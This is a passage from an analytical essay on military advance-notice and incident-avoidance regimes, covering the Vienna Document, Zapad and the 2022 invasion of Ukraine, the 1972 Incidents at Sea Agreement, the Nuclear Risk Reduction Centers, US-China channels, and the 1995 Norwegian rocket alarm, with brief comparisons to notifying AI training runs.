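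| Observers | If the host chooses | From 17,000 troops; 5,000 for landings and drops | From 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces; 3,500 troops for landings and drops |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each state | Up to three a year in each state, plus evaluation visits |

### From the annual calendar to the observers' bus

Suppose Norway plans an exercise with 18,000 troops, many of them American, to start on 1 September 2027. Norway must give notice because the exercise takes place on its territory, and would have to even if no Norwegian soldiers took part. The United States must also give notice if its own contingent reaches the threshold. The following timetable comes from the Stockholm text and remains in the Vienna Document.

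- By 15 November 2026, Norway lists the exercise in its annual calendar, which it sends to every other participating state. The entry gives the name, purpose, area, number of troops and length of the exercise, and a 14-day period in which it should start.
- By 21 July 2027, 42 days ahead, Norway sends the notice itself, along with an invitation to observers.
- By 11 August, 21 days after the invitation, the other states reply with the names and ranks of their observers, two at most from each. Norway may take silence as a refusal.
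- By the start of the programme, the observers have arrived and the host takes over their transport, meals and lodging.

The notice is much more detailed than one for a missile launch. It names the command in charge and breaks down the troops, divisions, tanks and artillery by state. It also gives the number and type of helicopters, the expected number of aircraft sorties, the coordinates of the area, and the dates, place and tactical purpose of each phase, from the arrival of the troops to their departure. A neighbour's intelligence staff can compare all this with what they see and ask about specific discrepancies, such as a tank regiment in the wrong place or still in the field a week after the recovery phase.

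Very large exercises need longer warning. Under the Stockholm text, a state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it had listed the exercise in the calendar, and for more than 75,000 it had to inform the others by 15 November two years earlier. The Vienna Document allows each state only one exercise above 40,000 troops in three years. At this size the duty to announce also limits what a state can do, because a government that suddenly wants to hold an exercise with 80,000 troops can't do so without breaking its commitments.

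The host decides where observers go and may keep them out of restricted sites, but it must brief them daily, lend them equipment, and let them see major combat units and talk to commanders.

A state that suspects an unannounced exercise, or doubts that a notice was accurate, can request an inspection. It gives its reasons and specifies the area. The other state must reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request, even if it disputes the reasons. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to survey the area from the ground, the air or both, and they report to all participating states.

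No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. At 48 hours each, required inspections cover at most six days a year, and a state's allies could use up its quota with friendly visits in January. The Stockholm negotiators anticipated this, and in a chairman's statement annexed to the text, the participants promise not to use their alliances to get around the inspection system. The Vienna Document adds evaluation visits, which check the data on units and equipment that states exchange each December. A state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits.

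All these duties depend on the threshold, but the 1990 Vienna Document added a procedure that doesn't. A state can ask another to explain any unusual and unscheduled activity of military significance outside its troops' normal peacetime locations. The request must name the activity and the cause of concern, and the other state has 48 hours to answer. If the answer doesn't satisfy the state that asked, it can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours, and either side can bring in all the participating states. The procedure gives no right to a true answer, and a state that doesn't answer faces no penalty except that the other states can see it hasn't.

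### The first year under Stockholm

Czechoslovak officers went to West Germany, France and Britain in 1987 to watch NATO's exercises under the new rules. *Zkušenosti z výsledků účasti československých pozorovatelů na cvičeních NATO* (Frank, 1988) reviews what they found. Frank, a major general writing in a Warsaw Pact military journal, had reason to find fault with NATO, but he names the exercises, gives the numbers, and concedes points that a propagandist would have left out.

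His main complaint is that Western armies had kept exercises below the notification threshold. The number of notifiable exercises on the territory of NATO's European members fell from 30 in 1986 to 17 in the plans for 1987. (Frank calls this a drop of more than half, but it's 43%.) West Germany held its divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops, so only four crossed the threshold, compared with seven the year before. Italy removed divisions from its army's structure and stopped exercising above brigade level. During the year the United States, West Germany, Britain and France cut troop numbers in several exercises they had already listed, and neutral Switzerland brought all of its exercises under 13,000. Luxembourg, Canada, Portugal and Italy sent neither a calendar nor a statement that they had nothing planned, so other states couldn't tell whether these four had no exercises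 to report or had failed to report them. Later versions of the document require a state with no notifiable exercises to say so.

Frank took all this for evasion. Some of it probably was, but a general who fields 12,000 troops instead of 15,000 makes his neighbour slightly safer, whatever his motive. Cost and environmental rules also pushed armies towards smaller exercises, and Frank mentions that West German nature protection laws restricted where troops could go. Many higher headquarters switched to exercises with staff officers, maps and few troops, which fall below any troop threshold. NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise, which alarmed some Soviet officials, was of this kind.

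Frank's argument about the total is stronger. NATO concentrated its exercises in September and October, and he counts nearly 250,000 troops and 2,700 tanks close to the East German and Czechoslovak borders in those weeks. He accepts that no single exercise was threatening. But the threshold applied to each exercise separately, so no government had to announce the total. Still, the notices gave dates and areas, so officers in Prague could add up the forces, which is more than they could have done under the Helsinki rules.

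The observers' experience varied with the host. At Kecker Spatz, a joint French and West German exercise, the West Germans briefed them at divisional and brigade command posts and gave real figures for personnel and equipment. The French kept them out of every command post and briefed them from a blank road map spread over a car. The observers missed the main event, a crossing of the Danube near Kelheim that President Mitterrand and Chancellor Kohl came to see. On some days they spent three or four hours in transport helicopters, where 25 to 30 people shared about eight side windows. Observation took up about 75% of the time set aside for it at Kecker Spatz, 25% at a West German exercise called Goldener Löwe, and 15% at Extel-3 in France.

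Frank concluded that a well-prepared observer could do the job and that the West had managed to hide whatever it wanted to. Both conclusions can be true, because observers who saw three divisions packing up their equipment could say with some confidence that those divisions were going home, but couldn't learn much about how NATO planned to fight. The Stockholm rules didn't entitle them to that information.

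### Zapad and the arithmetic of a split exercise

Zapad is a large exercise that Russia and Belarus hold every four years. Before the 2017 exercise, the two governments declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number at which they would have had to invite observers. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, said the real figure was above 100,000. Most Western analysts who studied the exercise afterwards put the number in the tens of thousands, still several times the declared figure.

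| Exercise | Declared for the main exercise | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 in Russia and Belarus | More than 100,000 (von der Leyen); tens of thousands (later analysts) |
| Zapad 2021 | 12,800 in Belarus | About 200,000 in all (Russia's defence ministry) |
| Zapad 2025 | About 7,000 in Belarus, 1,000 of them Russian | About 30,000 (Lithuania's military); 100,000 (Putin) |

Much of the gap comes from what each side counted. Russia and Belarus counted the troops in one exercise on a listed set of training grounds. Western governments added drills that Russia's fleets, airborne troops and other districts were running in the same weeks. The duty covers forces in the same exercise activity "under a single operational command", which helps a state that wants to report a small number. A state that runs five drills of 8,900 troops each, under separate commands, has 44,500 soldiers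 in the field and does not have to give notice of any of them. If it runs four drills of 12,900 each, it has 51,600 soldiers in the field and must give notice of all four drills, but does not have to invite observers. An AI rule that counted the computing power of each training run separately would leave the same loophole.

The dispute partly reversed in 2021, when Moscow publicly claimed 200,000 participants, more than fifteen times the number declared for Belarus, and many Western analysts thought the claim was inflated. Russia had reason to give a large number to its own public and a small one to other governments in Vienna. The two figures could be consistent if the larger one covers everything that happened under the Zapad label, but a neighbour can't judge the danger from either.

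Belarus did better in 2025. It first said that more than 13,000 troops would take part, which would have obliged it to invite observers. In May it said it would cut the number by nearly half and move the main activity away from its western border. That put the force on its territory below the notice threshold, but it still invited observers. Officers from 23 countries, including the United States, Turkey and Hungary, came and saw the Belarusian part of the exercise. Putin then announced that 100,000 troops had taken part in all.

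### Exercises without warning

Commanders want to know whether their units can move at no notice, and they can't test this if foreign ministries have known the date for six weeks. The Stockholm negotiators therefore waived advance notice for exercises that come as a surprise to the troops. The state must still give notice when the troops start to move, but it need not invite observers unless the activity lasts longer than 72 hours.

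NATO used the exemption in 1987, the first year it applied. Frank reports that West German, American and Italian commands held three alerts that year, each with well over 13,000 participants, and he accepts that the notices complied with the rules.

Russia made far greater use of the exemption after 2013, when its defence ministry revived large surprise checks of combat readiness. On 26 February 2014 Putin ordered a check involving about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day armed men without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. The exemption lets a state move a large force without advance notice and without inviting observers for three days, and the parliament was seized within that period. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, complained before Zapad 2017 that Russia had not opened any exercise to compulsory observation since the end of the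 Cold War.

The rest of the Vienna Document was still of some use to Ukraine in 2014. Armed men turned back the first international team at the entrance to Crimea in March, but by October, according to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*, 27 states had carried out 19 verification actions on Ukrainian territory.

### Russia's complaints about NATO

Russian officials have long argued that the rules suit NATO. The Stockholm and Vienna texts count land forces, and cover air and naval forces mainly when they support a land exercise. NATO's greatest advantages are at sea and in the air, and for decades it has resisted Russian proposals for naval measures. The alliance also spreads its large exercises over several countries and months. In 2024, about 90,000 troops took part in Steadfast Defender, a chain of separate exercises. This is hard to distinguish in form from what NATO criticises in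 Russia's Zapad exercises.

Some recent NATO exercises also fall between 9,000 and 13,000 troops. Estonia began Spring Storm with 12,000 troops in May 2026, according to News.ru's *Крупнейшие военные учения начались в Эстонии* (2026). Rambler's *США впервые не приняли участия в маневрах НАТО на востоке Европы* (2026) gives 10,000 for Steadfast Dart 26, which it calls NATO's largest exercise of the year. These totals include sailors and aircrew, so the count of land troops under the Vienna rules may be lower. The News.ru article also mentions criticism of Northern Strike 26, an artillery exercise in Finland about 70 km from Russia's border, but the Vienna Document has no rule about distance, unlike the India–Pakistan agreement on missile tests. An artillery exercise with 3,000 soldiers needs no notice whether it takes place next to a border or 1,000 km away.

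The complaint about closeness seems fair to me as a matter of drafting, since a neighbour's fear depends on distance as well as size. 

The complaint about splitting exercises is weaker, because NATO members have generally announced their largest exercises and opened them to observers. Norway did so for Trident Juncture in 2018, which involved about 50,000 troops, and Russia and Belarus sent observers.

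### The winter of 2021–22

In the spring of 2021, Russia moved large forces towards Ukraine, and its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called the move a readiness check in response to NATO's activity. Ukraine used the procedure for unusual activities, but Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. Later in April, Shoigu declared the check over and ordered the troops back to base, though much of their equipment stayed behind.

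The forces grew again in the autumn, and by December Western governments put them at about 100,000. Russian officials replied that their country could move troops on its own territory as it pleased. On 17 December Russia published a draft agreement with NATO that would have banned exercises above brigade level in a zone on both sides of the border. A brigade has a few thousand troops, so this limit was far stricter than the Vienna thresholds. But the draft also required NATO to pull back the forces it had deployed in eastern Europe since 1997, and NATO refused.

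On 18 January 2022 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise called Allied Resolve. They named the training grounds and gave 10 to 20 February as the dates of the main phase. Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexander Fomin, said the forces would stay below the level at which the Vienna Document requires notice. Stoltenberg said on 3 February that NATO expected 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus, more than three times that level.

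Other states then tried each of the tools they had. Latvia asked to inspect an area in Russia between 24 and 29 January, and Russia refused, citing COVID-19. On 10 February the Baltic states asked Belarus to explain the exercise. Ukraine sent Russia a formal request the next day, and on 13 February its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia had not answered within the 48 hours. He asked for a meeting with Russia and all the other participating states. Belarus was more forthcoming, and agreed with Ukraine that each would let the other's military attaché visit its exercises.

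The participating states met on 18 February without Russia. The American ambassador, Michael Carpenter, told them that Russia had probably massed between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, including Russian-backed separatists, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. Two days later, when Allied Resolve was due to end, Belarus's defence minister said that it would continue. On 24 February Russian troops crossed from Belarus and advanced towards Kyiv.

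The announcements gave a name, some places and an end date for a force that was about to invade. The end date was false, and every outside estimate contradicted the claim about size. Anyone who relied on the announcements alone would have expected the troops to go home. Satellite images showed Russian equipment near the Ukrainian border, far from the main training grounds the announcements listed.

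Russia's refusal to answer looks like a clearer warning in hindsight than it was at the time. Russia had also refused in April 2021 and no invasion followed, so its neighbours could infer little from its silence. Western governments relied on satellites and other intelligence for their warnings. The Vienna procedures helped in a smaller way, by letting Ukraine ask a formal question that Russia had to answer or visibly ignore, and by providing a meeting where the United States could present its figures to Russia's neighbours.

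### What remains in 2026

The Vienna Document has no expiry date and is still in force on paper. States continue to exchange calendars and data under it, but by Western accounts Russia has withheld its annual data since 2023. Russia still attends meetings of the Vienna forum that oversees the document. Novosti's *Zapad se zaglavljuje u militarizaciji* (2026) reports that the Russian delegate, Yulia Zhdanova, accused Western countries there in September 2026 of ending a whole series of OSCE military agreements through militarisation. Belarus's invitations in 2025 show that a government can still use the observation rules when it wants to reassure its neighbours.

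Efforts to lower the thresholds had failed long before the invasion, mainly because any change needs the consent of all 57 participating states. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* presents that year's version as the end of an 11-year deadlock, but the states had not changed the thresholds. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reports that a resolution before the assembly that year called for lower thresholds. The assembly can only make recommendations, and in 2012 and 2013 governments agreed only to additions to the document, one of which asked states to announce some major activities below the thresholds.

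After 2014 Western governments wanted the Vienna Document to have lower thresholds and more inspections. Russia said it would not discuss updating the document while NATO was trying to contain Russia. In February 2021 senior Russian delegates stayed away from the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine for the first time, according to the Security and Human Rights Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document*. Some Russian experts were keener on reform, and the Moscow think tank PIR Center (2022) published practical recommendations for it. PIR Center called the document one of the few working mechanisms of military co-operation in Europe.

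Lower thresholds would have made observation compulsory at Zapad 2017 and Zapad 2021, which both stayed a few hundred troops below the existing threshold. They would have done little in February 2022, when Russia's forces in Belarus were already far above that threshold and Russia denied it. OSCE Secretary General Feridun Sinirlioğlu seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In June 2026 he proposed replacing the exchange of old data with a shared, constantly updated picture of military activity, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026). That would make a false notice easier to expose, but, like changing the thresholds, it would require unanimous consent.

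## Managing encounters at sea and running a notification channel

A government can announce a missile test or an exercise in advance because it schedules them, but near misses at sea are unplanned. When two rival destroyers meet in open water, each captain has minutes to work out what the other will do, and an office in the capital can do little to help. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this danger mainly through rules of behaviour, signals between ships and a yearly meeting of naval officers, and advance notice played only a small part.

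### Collisions and low passes in the 1960s

The Soviet navy stayed mostly near its own coast until the 1960s. It then grew quickly and began to follow American fleets in the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Mediterranean. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how both navies harassed each other. Captains steered their ships at each other to see who would turn first, or deliberately bumped the other ship, which sailors call shouldering. Pilots flew low over decks. Crews aimed guns and missile launchers at each other, tracked each other with the radar that guides weapons, and shone searchlights at the other ship's bridge.

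In the Sea of Japan, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships while trying to keep them away from the aircraft carrier *Hornet*, whose planes were flying. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed into the water, killing its whole crew. An encounter like that could start a fight if the carrier's officers mistook a close pass for an attack, or if the bomber crashed and commanders in its home country believed the carrier had shot it down.

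The United States had proposed talks earlier that spring, before the bomber crash that Alberque and colleagues treat as the event that led to them. The Soviet Union took until November 1970 to accept. According to the encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staff negotiated the text in two sessions of nine days each. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev.

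### What the 1972 agreement contains

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) requires ships to stay well clear of each other and forbids them to disrupt the other side's formations. A ship shadowing another must keep far enough away not to endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. A 1973 protocol also bans simulated attacks on merchant ships and other non-military vessels. The agreement covers submarines only on the surface, because the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submerged ones.

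The rules give no minimum distance. The Soviet delegation asked for one in the first round of talks, but the Americans refused, presumably because it would have kept their own ships and aircraft further from the Soviet forces they wanted to watch. A fixed distance would have been easier to enforce, but it would also have let pilots fly right up to the limit, just as armies in Europe later held exercises just under the 13,000-troop threshold. The rules instead use the phrase "well clear", which leaves the captain, and the officers who later review his conduct, to judge what distance is safe.

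A captain who follows the rules can still surprise the other side by turning. The agreement therefore provides for special signals, which the two navies adopted as a joint code in 1974. The U.S. Navy's instructions to its crews, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), list about 50 of them. A ship can send them by flag, flashing light or radio. "UY1" followed by "120" means that a carrier is about to launch or land aircraft on a course of 120 degrees. "RU2" followed by "5" means that the ship will start turning to port in about five minutes, and "RU8" means that a submarine will surface within two miles in the next half hour. The other ship answers "ZL1" if it has understood and "ZL3" if it has not. Neither crew needs to know the other's language. One signal invites the other ship to practise the code.

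These signals give captains a few minutes' warning of each other's actions, much as advance notice warns governments. Only Article VI of the agreement requires advance notice in the usual sense. Each side must warn ships and aircraft, normally three to five days ahead, of any planned action that could endanger them, such as live firing. The warnings go out through ordinary public services, as NOTAMs (originally "notices to airmen") for aircraft and NAVAREA warnings for ships. NAVAREAs are the areas into which the world's oceans are divided for issuing these warnings. A Soviet captain therefore learned of an American firing exercise the same way a Norwegian trawler's crew did. States that never signed INCSEA also use these services. China, for example, regularly issues warnings for missile launches, space launches and live-fire exercises.

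This kind of warning is useful for a firing area that stays in one place for a stated period, but it doesn't help ships that meet by chance. To deal with encounters that go badly, the agreement also has the navies report incidents to each other through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, and meet once a year to review how the agreement is working.

Under the American instructions, a ship with a complaint reports it by message straight away, so that navy headquarters can raise it promptly with the Russian attaché. A detailed written report follows within 15 working days, with a timeline, a reconstruction on a chart, and preferably video with part of the reporting ship in the foreground to indicate distance. An American ship that the Russians accuse must also report. Both sets of reports go to the yearly review. INCSEA has no inspectors, but at least two crews witness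 each encounter, and each knows that the other may be filming.

### Counting incidents before and after

The figure most often used to show that the agreement worked is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo took it from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, written more than 30 years later. According to FAS, John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985, without giving numbers, that incidents had become much rarer than before the agreement.

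A later count is hard to reconcile with the first one. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018) covers David Winkler's history of the agreement, which lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the American navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, or about seven a year. At 40 a year, the Americans and Soviets alone would have passed 300 before the end of 1980. Incidents may have kept falling steeply, but the two counts probably also use different definitions.

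The totals also depend on how conscientiously crews report incidents. In March 2022 the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a service-wide message, said that crews were underreporting incidents with Russia and that this weakened the American position at the yearly review. It added that an encounter officers had judged "safe and professional" could still break the agreement. Better relations and the American withdrawal from Vietnam probably also reduced encounters in the early 1970s, so even an accurate count could not show how much of the fall was due to INCSEA.

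The agreement faced a harder test than usual in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Pedrozo writes that the two navies had no serious incident, and gives the agreement part of the credit.

INCSEA covers only waters outside the territorial sea, so it did not apply to the best-known collision after 1972. On 12 February 1988, two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. Ships of any country may cross a territorial sea if they do no harm there, a right known as innocent passage, but the Soviet Union held that foreign warships needed permission. The American ships were there to contest that rule.

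The dispute ended in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September 1989, when the two governments issued a joint statement that warships have the right of innocent passage and that "neither prior notification nor authorization is required". A duty to give notice was part of what the United States opposed, because having to announce a passage is a step towards having to ask for permission. Governments may have the same worry about announcing an AI training run.

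More recent violations have been plainer. In April 2016 Russian Su-24 attack aircraft repeatedly flew past the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, once at an estimated 30 feet, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). A Russian fighter rolled around an American reconnaissance plane the same week. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes these incidents as rare hiccups in a 44-year accord. The passes by the *Donald Cook* look deliberate, and a rule of conduct has little effect on a pilot whose commanders want him to break it. The two navies reaffirmed the agreement in Naples that June.

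### Why the agreement lasted and who copied it

INCSEA renews automatically every three years unless one side withdraws, and neither has. Alberque and colleagues write that the annual review has taken place every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports that the 2021 review took place in Moscow on 25 May. The reviews cover practical matters: the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) lists Russian interceptions of American aircraft and encounters between ships over the past year.

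The officers at these meetings have commanded ships, and they can tell a clumsy manoeuvre from a hostile one when they see the film. The American instructions also separate the exchanges from diplomacy. Officers are told not to call a message to the attaché a protest, and if the government wants to protest, it uses its diplomats. A navy can then accept that one of its captains made a mistake without its government having to back down.

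Low publicity also helped. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the agreement and saying that the pilot would be punished. A U.S. Naval Institute article that quotes Schoette notes that commanders are now more likely to learn of an incident from social media. An admiral will find it harder to admit a mistake when the video is already public. Both delegations gathered at the Naval Observatory in Washington for the agreement's 40th anniversary. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, suggested that the silence around the 50th might not be a bad thing.

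The agreement also benefited both navies, which wanted to sail freely all over the world and broadly agreed on the law that let them do so. Pedrozo adds that a direct relationship with the American navy raised the Soviet navy's standing in a country that had always thought of itself as a land power.

The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, is less impressed. He argues from American records that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other aims, and that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation. That seems right about the rivalry, since the two fleets went on shadowing each other until the Soviet Union collapsed. But it is safer for two navies to argue over video footage in a conference room than to collide at sea.

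Many other countries copied the agreement. Alberque and colleagues list 17 similar agreements, from one between Portugal and the Soviet Union in 1984 to one among the Caspian Sea states in 2018, and 11 of them date from 1986 to 1991. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with such agreements, including the Netherlands, which Alberque and colleagues omit. These agreements are separate, and according to the American instructions, an ally's table of signals may differ from the American one. A Russian captain who sees a NATO formation might therefore have to work out which country's code a signal comes from.

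### Two agreements from 1989

In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the Soviet and American armed forces set up something like INCSEA for land and territorial waters. A joint working group met six times and used the naval agreement as its model. Crowe and the chief of the Soviet General Staff signed the result in Moscow on 12 June 1989. The text, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), covers four kinds of activity by forces operating near each other in peacetime:

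- entering the other side's territory by mistake or in an emergency;
- using a laser that could injure people or damage equipment;
- hampering the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area", a region that both have agreed to treat as risky;
- interfering with the networks through which the other side commands its forces.

The U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace in October 1962 is an example of the first kind. Under the 1989 agreement, its pilot would have had to keep trying to reach the Soviet side by radio, and Soviet controllers would have had to give him instructions and whatever help they could. If he had landed where they told him to, they would have had to look after him and protect his aircraft.

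The rule on lasers comes closest to advance notice. Troops who intend to use a laser that could do harm must first try to notify the other side's troops nearby. If troops detect interference with their command networks, they may notify the forces they suspect of causing it, who must stop if they find that they are. This lets both sides treat the interference as an accident until they know otherwise. A Joint Military Commission reviews compliance, normally once a year.

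The second agreement of 1989 covers military exercises, which governments do schedule in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in Wyoming on 23 September, the day of their joint statement on innocent passage. Each side must give at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year that involves heavy bombers. Many bombers taking off at once could look like the start of a nuclear attack, so notice has the same benefit as it does for a missile test. However, a government that holds two such exercises in a year has to announce only one. In April 2025 the State Department reported that the agreement was still in force.

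### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Notices under the strategic exercises agreement go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The idea came from a group in Congress led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner (Warner had signed the 1972 agreement as navy secretary). In November 1983 they proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow, which would handle routine notices in normal times and provide a reliable line in a crisis. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to study the idea, and the two governments signed an agreement in September 1987. Handling routine notices became most of the centers' work.

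The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Duty officers work around the clock, with translators and arms control experts. When a military command plans a notifiable activity, it passes the details to its country's center, which sends them to the other capital in an agreed format. The receiving officer confirms receipt and forwards the message to the agencies that need it.

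A notice with fixed fields for the date, place and type of missile leaves little to misjudge, and staff can process it at any hour. The ships' signal code works on the same principle. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, exchanged long letters, and a translator who misjudged the tone of one could have done real damage.

Under New START alone, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023, about six a day over the treaty's first 12 years. Most were about changes to missiles, bombers and bases. These notices largely stopped when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. After that, the centers had mainly launches and exercises to report.

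In June 2013 Obama and Putin agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents as well. An attack on a power company's computers may seem to come from Russia when the Russian government has nothing to do with it, and either side could use the channel to ask the other before retaliating. In the channel's best-known use, shortly before the 2016 American election, the Obama administration warned Moscow about Russian interference. The message arrived, but Russia denied any involvement, and the Americans could not use the channel to test the denial. Adding cyber incidents to the existing centers was easy, but getting a truthful answer was harder because the complaint was about a covert operation, which a government has a strong reason to lie about.

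### The United States and China

American and Chinese forces began to meet more often at sea in the 1990s, but the two governments never adopted the INCSEA model. Alberque and colleagues say China resisted it because it implied a degree of hostility that Beijing said did not exist. Pedrozo, who advised on American policy during the negotiations, says American officials consistently rejected it too. In 2011 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Gary Roughead, said the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions were enough. By 2012 the Americans were proposing measures based on INCSEA, and China again objected that the model came from the Cold War.

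The governments settled for four weaker arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the two sides agreed | How it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | To hold a yearly meeting on safety at sea, with working groups and special meetings | As many as 40 meetings in a year, with frequent suspensions |
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | A secure line between the two defence ministries | Some successful calls, many failed attempts |
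| Memorandum on air and maritime encounters, 2014, with a 2015 supplement on aircraft | Rules of behaviour and signals much like INCSEA's, on a voluntary basis | China does not apply it in waters it claims |
| Memorandum on major military activities, 2014 | A voluntary framework for exchanging information | Neither side has to announce anything |

The 1998 agreement requires China and the United States only to meet, on an agreed agenda, and to keep their discussions confidential. Its weakness showed after 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the crew for 11 days until the American ambassador negotiated their release. The special meeting under the agreement did not take place until September, in Guam, five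 months after the collision.

The telephone link is slower than it should be. Its rules ask for 48 hours' notice of a call except in an emergency, so an ordinary call between defence ministers needs more notice than an intercontinental missile test. China did not place a call until 2019. Chinese officers also need the Communist Party's approval before they speak to the Americans, which makes it hard for them to answer during an incident, before the Party has decided what to say.

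China has also used military contact as a reward or punishment. It cut off defence talks in August 2022, and Pentagon reports to Congress describe a longer record of China cancelling meetings when it took offence. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Senior contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met that November. The Soviet Union and Russia also often quarrelled with Washington, but they mostly didn't let those disputes disrupt the yearly naval review.

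Pedrozo argued in 2012 against an American INCSEA with China, partly because China's navy, which had no aircraft carriers, did not deserve to be treated as an equal. That argument is weaker now that China has three carriers, but his other objections still matter. China says foreign militaries may not carry out surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast, and the United States disagrees. An agreement on how American ships should behave there would imply that they had a right to be there. Much of the danger also came from vessels that a pact between navies would not bind. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency halt.

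The same gap remains in the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014 with many of INCSEA's signals. China does not apply it to its coast guard. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, written after a Chinese warship nearly hit the destroyer *Decatur* in 2018, argues that a binding agreement would force the two governments to address their different interpretations of the law. But they have known about those differences for decades and have preferred voluntary agreements because neither will give up its position. The two militaries resumed their maritime meetings in 2024 and revived a working group on crisis communications that October. In September 2026 the two governments also announced a channel for AI incidents.

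## Judging whether notice has made conflict less likely

No missile test has started a nuclear war, but that is very weak evidence about whether advance notice reduces the risk. The Soviet Union and the United States tested intercontinental missiles for about 31 years before the 1988 agreement, and Russia and the United States have done so for 38 years under it. If the risk is independent and equal from year to year within each period, 31 years without a war are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any annual risk up to about 9%, and 38 years with any up to about 8%. The record is therefore consistent with notice having cut the risk tenfold and also with its having had no effect.

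Better evidence comes from smaller events that happen more often, such as an alert at an air base or a grounded airline fleet. A researcher can compare how often alarms followed activities the rival knew about, unannounced activities, and activities that a state announced badly, for example too late or to the wrong office. Governments tend to announce more when they get on well, and they are also harder to frighten then, so a fair test compares the same two countries in the same period. A researcher can also trace a single message from the sender to the warning crew and check whether anyone used it to dismiss an alarm.

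The three cases below all went wrong in some way. They show how notice fails, but they are poor evidence of how often it works, because nobody writes a history of the times a crew matches a track to a message and carries on with its shift.

### Norway's research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket's planned peak was about 1,500 km. Russian warning officers took it for a possible missile attack. The alert reached President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the portable equipment through which he could authorise a launch, according to a former Russian diplomat quoted in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020).

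Norway's foreign ministry had written to countries in the region about launches planned for January and February. The Oslo Nuclear Project, a Norwegian research group that used new archival sources, confirms that Norway had notified the Russian authorities. The Norwegians were shocked when Russian media reported that the military had shot down a missile.

It is less clear what happened to the message inside Russia. The Nuclear Museum blames a bureaucratic error and says the radar crews never heard about the launch. Another possibility is that an official registered the letter but did not notice that this rocket was much bigger than earlier ones. Andøya had launched more than 600 rockets by then, so one more would hardly have stood out.

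These explanations call for different remedies. If the letter got lost, Norway needed the warning center itself to confirm receipt. If someone read it and filed it, Norway needed to state prominently in the letter that this rocket would fly much higher than earlier ones. No agreement required either step, since the 1988 duty applied only to American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range missiles. Requiring both would probably have prevented the alarm with very little extra work.

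Andøya's earlier launches are an imperfect comparison. They involved the same range and the same neighbour and are not known to have caused a similar alarm, but the rockets were smaller, so the calm can't be attributed to notice alone.

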